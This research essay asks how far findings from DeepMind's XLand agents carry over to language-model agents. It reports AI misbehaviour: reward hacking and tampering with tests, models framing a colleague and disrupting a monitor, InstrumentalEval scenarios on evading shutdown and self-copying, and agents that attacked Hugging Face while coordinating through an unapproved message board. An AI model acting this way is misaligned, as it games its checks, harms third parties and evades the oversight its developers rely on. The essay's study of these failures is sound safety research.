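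This is some of the strongest evidence that a model learned a goal rather than a routine. The model took long and unfamiliar routes to a high score, as an agent that valued a complete view of a room would find a way round a screen. It also expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader in its written reasoning. Satisfying a grader had been rewarded in every training environment, so training averaged over tasks would favour that goal. But a broad disposition to look for a way past any grader that is present could produce much the same behaviour, and would also explain why the model behaved well when no grader was present.

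The trained model had also done much more reinforcement learning than the starting model, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the change came from the loopholes. Training a copy of the starting model for as long in repaired versions of the same 80 environments would show this.

### When the prompt asks for the exploit

How the training prompt describes an exploit can affect what a model learns from it. Two papers from October 2025 tested inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaves it out at test time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of unwanted behaviour. To inoculate a model against reward hacking, they changed the prompt to ask for code that works on the tests provided and fails on other inputs. Across four settings, models trained this way learned less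 of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the skills that training was meant to teach.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on responses that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When they told the model in the training prompts that it always spoke Spanish, it learned the general habit of using capitals but still answered in English at test time, because the prompts had already accounted for the Spanish.

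Their proposed explanation is that a requested behaviour is less surprising, so training has less to change. In an invented example, a model gives an exploit a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt and 90% when the prompt asks for it. The training loss is −log p, which comes to

−log 0.01 ≈ 4.6 and −log 0.90 ≈ 0.1

Training with the ordinary prompt has to make the exploit much more likely, and may do so by changing how the model behaves in general. When the prompt requests the exploit, the model already produces it, so training has little to change. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that drew out the behaviour most strongly before training also gave the best protection, as this explanation predicts.

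Two models can therefore train on exactly the same responses and acquire different habits, depending on how the prompt describes those responses. Tan and colleagues use this to explain why, in earlier work, training on insecure code made models misbehave more widely, but less so when the prompts presented the code as educational. In that sense, what a behaviour means to the model affects how far it spreads. This does not require the model to treat cheating as wrong, since the same effect appears in the Spanish example, where nobody had forbidden Spanish.

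The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. Khalifa and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to exploit the loophole during training and removed the instruction for testing, which almost eliminated cheating. But the model also solved fewer puzzles honestly early in training and only partly recovered. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six prompts, and it learned to cheat under all of them, fastest when told to. Misalignment on the tests about framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor was highest with inoculation prompts, which are meant to reduce it. They ran each prompt only once, so the difference may be due to chance. Alternatively, asking for an exploit during reinforcement learning may make the model try it more often, which gives it more practice at cheating.

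XLand had no clear counterpart to this effect. The agent could not observe whether throwing a slab was permitted or against the rules. Researchers could change which habits the agent learned by changing the mix of tasks, but they could not change what it learned from an episode by describing the episode differently.

### Direct tests of instrumental goals

An older worry than reward hacking, set out by Ngo and colleagues, is that training will teach a model to pursue things that help with almost any goal, such as resources or staying in operation. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for signs of this at 16 points in the training of one open model, Olmo-3-7B-Think. The model first imitated examples, then learned from preferences between pairs of answers, and finally trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked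 rewards on problems such as mathematics and code.

At each stage, the model responded to the same 76 written scenarios from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. They cover six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, running copies of itself and deceiving people. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it showed the behaviour, and the table gives the percentage of answers that scored at least 0.5.

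| Stage of training | Answers showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Most of the early increase came before reinforcement learning began. The further rise to 46.1% may be partly noise, because it is a difference of six scenarios out of 76 and the nearest measurements on either side were 34.2% and 38.2%. The later decline is steadier and larger. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family also ended lower, at 22.4% compared with 35.5% after imitation, though the team didn't test it in between.

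The model saw the same scenarios every time, so some change during training must have made its answers differ. But the scenarios' wording helps explain why such answers appeared at all. One scenario describes sceptics who might disrupt a climate conference and invites the model to include "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice." A model that proposes something covert in reply may just be following the prompt's suggestion.

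Alparslan and colleagues labelled the scenarios by whether they used harmful language, served a social good or presented people as obstacles. Together these features explained about 15% of the variation in scores. The team also used a statistical adjustment to remove the pattern associated with harmful wording, and the final decline stayed the same. This second check adds little, because the average score at each of the 16 stages was identical to three decimal places before and after the adjustment, which suggests that the adjustment could change the averages almost not at all.

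The scoring is a bigger source of uncertainty. Gemini 2.0 Flash's judgments of the same answers matched GPT-4o's 68.75% of the time on average, and only 55.3% at the peak. The team also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model trained to reason at length. If reinforcement learning made the reasoning longer, some later answers could have been cut off before the model stated a plan, which would lower their scores. Counting the responses that reached the limit would show whether this mattered.

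Even if the decline is real, it is weak evidence about the conjecture that training across many tasks teaches a model to value resources. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for correct mathematics or code has little reason to acquire resources or preserve itself. A fair test would need to train models on tasks in which gathering resources or staying in operation regularly helps, as keys did in the maze, and then test them on tasks in which it doesn't. It would also need to record what agents do. InstrumentalEval scores only what a model writes, and a model could describe a plan it would never carry out or fail to mention one it would.

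### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that coordinated for several days through an unapproved message board.

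An attack that lasts several days takes persistence, which is also useful in ordinary work because an agent that gives up early will often fail. The agents may have learned this habit in training and carried it too far, like the agents that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. This cannot be established from the incident, which involved no comparison between agents with different training. The behaviour could also have come from the evaluation itself, the agents' instructions or their messages to one another, or from several of these causes together.

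Qi and colleagues offer indirect evidence that training contributed. Their model misbehaved in simulations based on this and other incidents only after the exploitable training. They conclude tentatively that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor. However, their model wasn't the one involved, and they deliberately gave it far more exploitable training than a developer would normally allow. In an assessment of security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic says it has renewed efforts to repair or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

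The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what such an investigation would have to establish, including whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. To find out, investigators would need earlier versions of the same agents, or copies trained without the suspected runs, and would have to run the same evaluation on all of them in a sealed simulation. Outside researchers can do this only if the developer gives them access to those models.

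## How far can results from simulated worlds be applied to language models?

Results from XLand and similar worlds can help us judge when training makes a language-model agent's habits helpful or excessive, but they don't explain much about where those habits come from. The XLand agents learned everything by acting, whereas a language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing before it attempts its first task.

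### The case for applying them

The best argument for applying the results to language models rests on the effects of training on varied tasks, which don't depend on simulated bodies or rooms. Such training raises the average score across tasks, so it favours behaviour that helps on most of them, such as looking before acting. Because a single network handles every task, it can reuse a routine once it has learned it. Both kinds of agent also show transfer. The Adaptive Agent experimented successfully under combinations of rules it had never encountered, and the model that Ritchie and colleagues trained on office work tested its code much more often when it wrote software.

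The point about averages is arithmetic, so it holds for any policy trained this way. The point about reuse is less certain. A network trained on millions of tasks can hardly store a separate routine for each, but Ritchie and colleagues trained a 122-billion-parameter network on only 363 tasks, and a network that large has room for many separate routines.

Similar behaviour may also have different causes. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) discuss this problem using the example of learned helplessness, in which a rat that has received inescapable shocks later fails to escape shocks it could avoid. Unlike the rat, a language model may have been trained on many descriptions of this failure, so it can give the expected response by extrapolating from text. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines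 or induced comparable states in them, and none had ruled out this explanation.

When an XLand agent moves cubes around until they satisfy its goal, it can't be following an account of how people solve puzzles. XLand therefore shows that reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour without human examples, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning produced similar behaviour in a language model.

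### Differences in tasks and goals

DeepMind's final XLand agents trained on millions of tasks, far more than in any of the published experiments on transfer in language models. But all these tasks shared the same physics, and their objects came in a few shapes and colours, so an unseen task was likely to closely resemble some of the training tasks. Language-model agents move between spreadsheets, websites and codebases, where even the available actions differ. We can't use a high success rate on unseen XLand tasks to estimate how often a habit would carry over between environments that differ this much.

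The goals also differ. Because an XLand goal is a list of options, a goal of the form "(A or B) and (C or D)" has to become four of them:

(A and C) or (A and D) or (B and C) or (B and D)

XLand's test goals allowed at most three options, so a goal that needs four falls outside them. The goal notation can require three particular pyramids to be near one another, but it has no general word for "all". A request such as "tidy up this folder" leaves the agent far more to work out than an XLand goal does.

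For unwanted habits, the most important difference between XLand and language-model training is how the goal relates to the reward. XLand's simulator calculates the reward from the same expression that the agent receives as its goal. The agent can satisfy that expression in a way nobody intended, but it can't earn ordinary reward while the expression is false. When language models train on programming, the request is separate from the tests that score the answer, so a model can earn reward without doing what was asked, which is known as reward hacking. The wording of the request can also change what a model learns from an exploit. XLand's results don't show how readily a language model would form a habit of tampering with tests.

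### A study that controlled what the model had read

Researchers usually can't tell whether a language model encountered a skill during pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by generating all the training text themselves. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems and then applied reinforcement learning.

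A program creates a diagram of quantities and the operations that connect them, then turns it into a story. Different stories can use the same calculation. For example, 4 + (2 × 4) = 12 gives the total for both "a zoo has 4 lions and twice as many elephants" and "a town has 4 primary schools and twice as many high schools." The number of operations, from 2 to 20, sets the difficulty. The program has every step of the correct solution, so the researchers could require the model to get each intermediate step right as well as the final answer.

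In the main experiment, the researchers pretrained models on zoo problems of every difficulty and varied how many school problems they added, all of the simplest kind, with two operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems of every difficulty, half about zoos and half about schools. In two further experiments, they varied the share of school problems in reinforcement learning. One of these used school problems of every difficulty in pretraining.

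| School problems in pretraining | School problems in reinforcement learning | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | No transfer |
| 0.1%, simplest only | 50% | No transfer |
| 1%, simplest only | 50% | Strong gains, even with 20 operations |
| 1%, simplest only | 0–1% | Very little transfer |
| 1%, simplest only | 10% | Gain of over 76 points |
| 0.1%, all difficulties | None | Substantial transfer |

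The 76-point gain is in pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is correct.

The models failed in the first two rows even though they had about 100,000 school problems to practise on. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model produces one. GRPO, the algorithm in this study, compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely, so it has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. If a model would solve a problem once in ten million attempts, even a million attempts would have about a 90% chance of containing no success.

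How much exposure a model needs depends on what the examples contain and on what it practises later. Zhang and colleagues say that exposure of about 1% is enough for reinforcement learning to build on, but in the last row 0.1% was enough because the school problems covered every difficulty. In the fourth row, 1% was not enough because the models had little or no practice with school problems during reinforcement learning.

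Difficulty had a similar effect. Models that had read problems with up to 10 operations improved most on harder problems when they practised on ones with 11 to 14. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard for them to make much progress. On problems within the range they had already read, reinforcement learning made a single attempt more reliable but did not raise pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. XLand's task filter also selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent.

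The synthetic setting limits what the study can show about real agents. The models have 100 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the office-trained model. They solve arithmetic problems in a fixed written format and never act in an environment, so they never have to search, check a file or recover from a failed command. A model that has read no school problems may also not know the words for schools, so it could fail because it doesn't understand the problem's wording rather than because it can't do the reasoning. A commercial language model would probably know these words.

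The percentages don't apply directly to commercial models either. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens, or pieces of text, so a 1% share is about 100 million tokens. A habit could make up a much smaller share of a commercial model's training data and still appear in more text.

### Creating a habit or strengthening one

The XLand agents learned useful behaviour through reinforcement learning, starting from random weights. This is compatible with the failures in the arithmetic study because random movement in XLand sometimes satisfies a goal by accident, which gives training something to reinforce, while random text almost never solves a word problem. The arithmetic models choose among 2,200 tokens at each position, so random choice would produce a particular string of ten tokens about once in 10³³ attempts. A language model needs another source for its first successes, usually pretraining.

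Studies of real language models mostly find that reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour the model already has. For example, the office-trained model tested its code in some software tasks before training, and training made the habit more common. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports a similar change in a model that had learned tool use by imitation. Reinforcement learning raised its tool calls from fewer than one per attempt to about one, and its accuracy on number puzzles also improved.

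Training can enable an agent to solve new tasks by strengthening behaviour it already has. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that an agent trained to use tools solved tasks that the original model did not, and that its lead grew as both were given more attempts. Training shifted the agent towards strategies the original model already had, and most of the improvement was in how the agent used retrieved information, not in what it searched for.

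*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the next action a small language model chose in the same situations before and after training. The trained version chose better in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a small grid game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%.

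An invented example shows how much recovery can matter. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, with a 10% chance of a mistake at each. One agent recovers from half its mistakes and another from 90%, and any other mistake ends the attempt. Their chances of finishing are

0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0035% and 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

Given 128 attempts, the better agent would almost certainly succeed at least once, while the other would have about a 0.4% chance. A researcher who counted completed tasks would conclude that training had created an ability, but counting recoveries would show that a common behaviour had become more common.

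Zhu and colleagues support this picture by measuring how improbable the trained agent's actions are under the original model. The trained agent's actions scored 12.2 on average, compared with 10.3 for the original model's own actions, where a higher score means less probable. However, the trained agent's complete successful attempts were far more probable under the trained model than under the original. This second comparison is less informative than it seems, because an agent's attempts tend to be more probable under its own policy, and the calculation also includes the wording of its reasoning.

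The same study provides some of the best evidence that a lesson from simulated worlds applies to language models. In both settings, agents became more selective about using a habit when training varied the condition that determined whether it was useful. Trying something and then correcting it takes time, and the trained agent's advantage shrank or even reversed when it had fewer turns. When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of turns during training, the resulting agents did better across different turn limits, and the quality of their individual actions declined less. In the shield-collecting world, longer training episodes had similarly taught agents when to stop.

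### Four explanations of one behaviour

A language-model agent that always opens the relevant files before it edits code may have a stored disposition that an editing request triggers. It may instead have learned a broader procedure for finding things out, such as identifying what it doesn't know and looking for the answer. It may work out each time that reading the files will help it make a correct edit. Or it may be continuing the session as a human programmer would, because its training text contains many records of programming sessions.

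These explanations can overlap. For instance, a stored disposition could have come from imitation, and reinforcement learning could then have strengthened it. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that in people, too, habit and goal-directed control can produce the same action, separately or together.

Psychologists separate habit from goal-directed control in animals by changing what an action is worth. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes experiments in which a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then feeds the rat until it is full and lets it press the lever again, but withholds the food so that the rat can't learn the lever's new value by pressing it. A rat that presses to get food should stop, while a rat that presses out of habit should continue. Rats tended to stop after moderate training but continue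 after extensive training.

Experimenters can also break the link between the action and its result. According to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), researchers classify behaviour as goal-directed if it changes after either kind of intervention. Making file inspection useless breaks the link, because opening a file no longer helps the agent make a correct edit, even though the edit is still valuable.

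To run such a test, an experimenter could put the full contents of every relevant file in the agent's instructions and make the command for opening files return a blank page. The experimenter would explain both facts in the instructions and give the agent a limited number of turns, with each command using one. For each explanation, the table shows what it predicts and a further test that would help to identify it.

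| Explanation | Prediction when told that inspection is useless | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Stored disposition | Keeps opening files if an editing request is the trigger | Stop rewarding inspection and see how slowly it fades |
| Learned procedure for finding things out | Stops if it accepts the supplied contents as the answer, perhaps after one check | Hide different information and supply an unfamiliar tool for finding it |
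| Fresh reasoning from the goal | Stops, unless it has a good reason to doubt the instructions | Give inspection a new use, such as creating an access record the user needs |
| Imitation of human text | Does whatever a person in a similar record would probably do | Change details that affect how programmers behave but not whether inspection helps |

An agent that keeps opening blank files is probably not reasoning well about its goal. If it stops, that rules out only a habit that every editing request triggers. An agent with the narrower habit "open files whose contents are missing" would also stop, and so would one that imitates a sensible programmer.

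The blank page is important because an agent may have good reason to distrust what it reads. Suppose the files could still be opened, and 2% of such instructions were out of date. If opening a file takes one turn and an edit based on old contents wastes 100, each check saves two turns on average for the one it uses. An agent that reasoned correctly would keep checking, and an experimenter might mistake this for a habit.

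The length of training can also help show whether a language model has stored the inspection habit or reasons its way to inspecting each time. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a simulated agent that was slower to give up an action that had become useless the longer it had previously earned reward for it. If reinforcement learning stored the inspection habit in a similar way, copies of a model saved later in training should take longer to lose it than earlier copies. If the model reasons afresh each time, there is no reason to expect this delay.

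Imitation is the hardest explanation to test because it can predict almost any reasonable behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking independent models to forecast what a person and a model would each do after reading the instructions. If the forecasts are right, imitation of human text remains a possible explanation. If they are wrong in the same way over repeated runs, researchers have a reason to examine the network itself.

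Telling an agent that inspection is useless may also affect it differently from letting it find out. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which people learned to fear a face by receiving a shock, watching someone else receive one, or hearing that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted when they could see the face clearly. When the face appeared too briefly to notice consciously, those who had only heard about the shock no longer reacted. A good test on language models would therefore include some agents that are told about the blank pages and others that discover them.

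Bauer and colleagues ran a similar test on the Adaptive Agent. They showed it a solution, and it stopped exploring if the solution was simple enough to remember. Imitation of human text couldn't explain that result, but it would be a plausible explanation if a language model did the same.

### From transfer to intrinsic goals

An agent may not value a habit even if it transfers widely, whether the habit comes from a stored disposition or from reasoning about the current goal.

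When Stooke and colleagues changed the XLand agent's goal halfway through an episode, its behaviour followed the new goal, so the current goal still governed what it did. The agents that collected useless keys show that this control can fail. To see why neither result settles what an agent values, compare how likely each would be under the two explanations:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the agent values the behaviour ÷ chance if it does not)

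An agent that valued having keys would collect useless ones, but so would an agent with a crude rule for fetching keys. If each agent has a 90% chance of collecting them, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the behavior doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. The goal change is equally uninformative about whether the agent valued searching, since an agent that did could have kept searching while it pursued the new goal.

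A result that is likely under only one explanation would change the odds much more. The lever test suggested for Keys and Chests could produce such a result, if the agent pulled the lever for useless keys instead of opening a chest. If an agent that valued keys had a 40% chance of doing this and one that didn't had a 2% chance, seeing it would multiply the odds that the agent valued keys by 20.

Language models could also acquire unwanted goals in a way that XLand agents could not. Human writing is full of characters who want money, power or survival, and a model can learn to imitate them before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning might then strengthen this behaviour, much as it built on a small number of school problems in the arithmetic study. This is only a conjecture, because Zhang and colleagues tested calculation, not motives. Still, the possibility means that a lack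 of such goals in XLand agents would give little reassurance about language models.

### Early readings of XLand

When DeepMind announced the XLand agents in 2021, commentators disagreed about how general their skills were. An AI safety researcher at DeepMind, giving his personal view, thought that an agent copes with changes in a feature of its world only if that feature varied in training. He called the work impressive but rejected the idea that the agents had learned general problem-solving strategies. He expected them to fail on goals that XLand's notation couldn't express, and in worlds that weren't very similar to XLand.

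Later experiments support his emphasis on variation, most directly those that varied the coin's position in CoinRun. His prediction about other environments is harder to assess, because Stooke and colleagues tested their agents only in XLand, and Bauer and colleagues tested theirs only in its successor. The arithmetic study qualifies the case for variation in language models, since practice on varied problems failed when the model lacked the foundation to learn them.

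A more excited commentator compared the XLand agent with GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model whose successors became far more capable as they grew larger. He expected that two more papers and a few orders of magnitude more computing power would produce an agent as significant as GPT-3. The Adaptive Agent, with its larger networks and bigger pool of tasks, fits the first part of this forecast. By 2026, the agents that could explore unfamiliar games and work with general software were built on language models. The commentator was right to expect rapid progress in general agents, but it didn't come mainly from making XLand agents bigger.

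One sceptic, who had worked on smaller simulated worlds, argued that this kind of training would cost too much to extend to realistic settings. Designers would have to build accurate physics, agents would exploit any flaws in it, and each agent would have to learn about the world from scratch. The sceptic suggested starting from a pretrained model instead, as later language-model agents did.

The objection about physics is weaker for agents that work with software, because they can train on real programs rather than simulated ones. The objection about flaws still applies. Models that learned to tamper with tests in a number puzzle had found a weakness in their training environment, as the sceptic expected agents to do in simulated physics. Other readers pointed out that the XLand agent often seemed to try things until something worked, which is less impressive than planning. That observation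 has some relevance to language models, because much of what Zhu and colleagues' agents gained from training was a better chance of recovering after a mistake.
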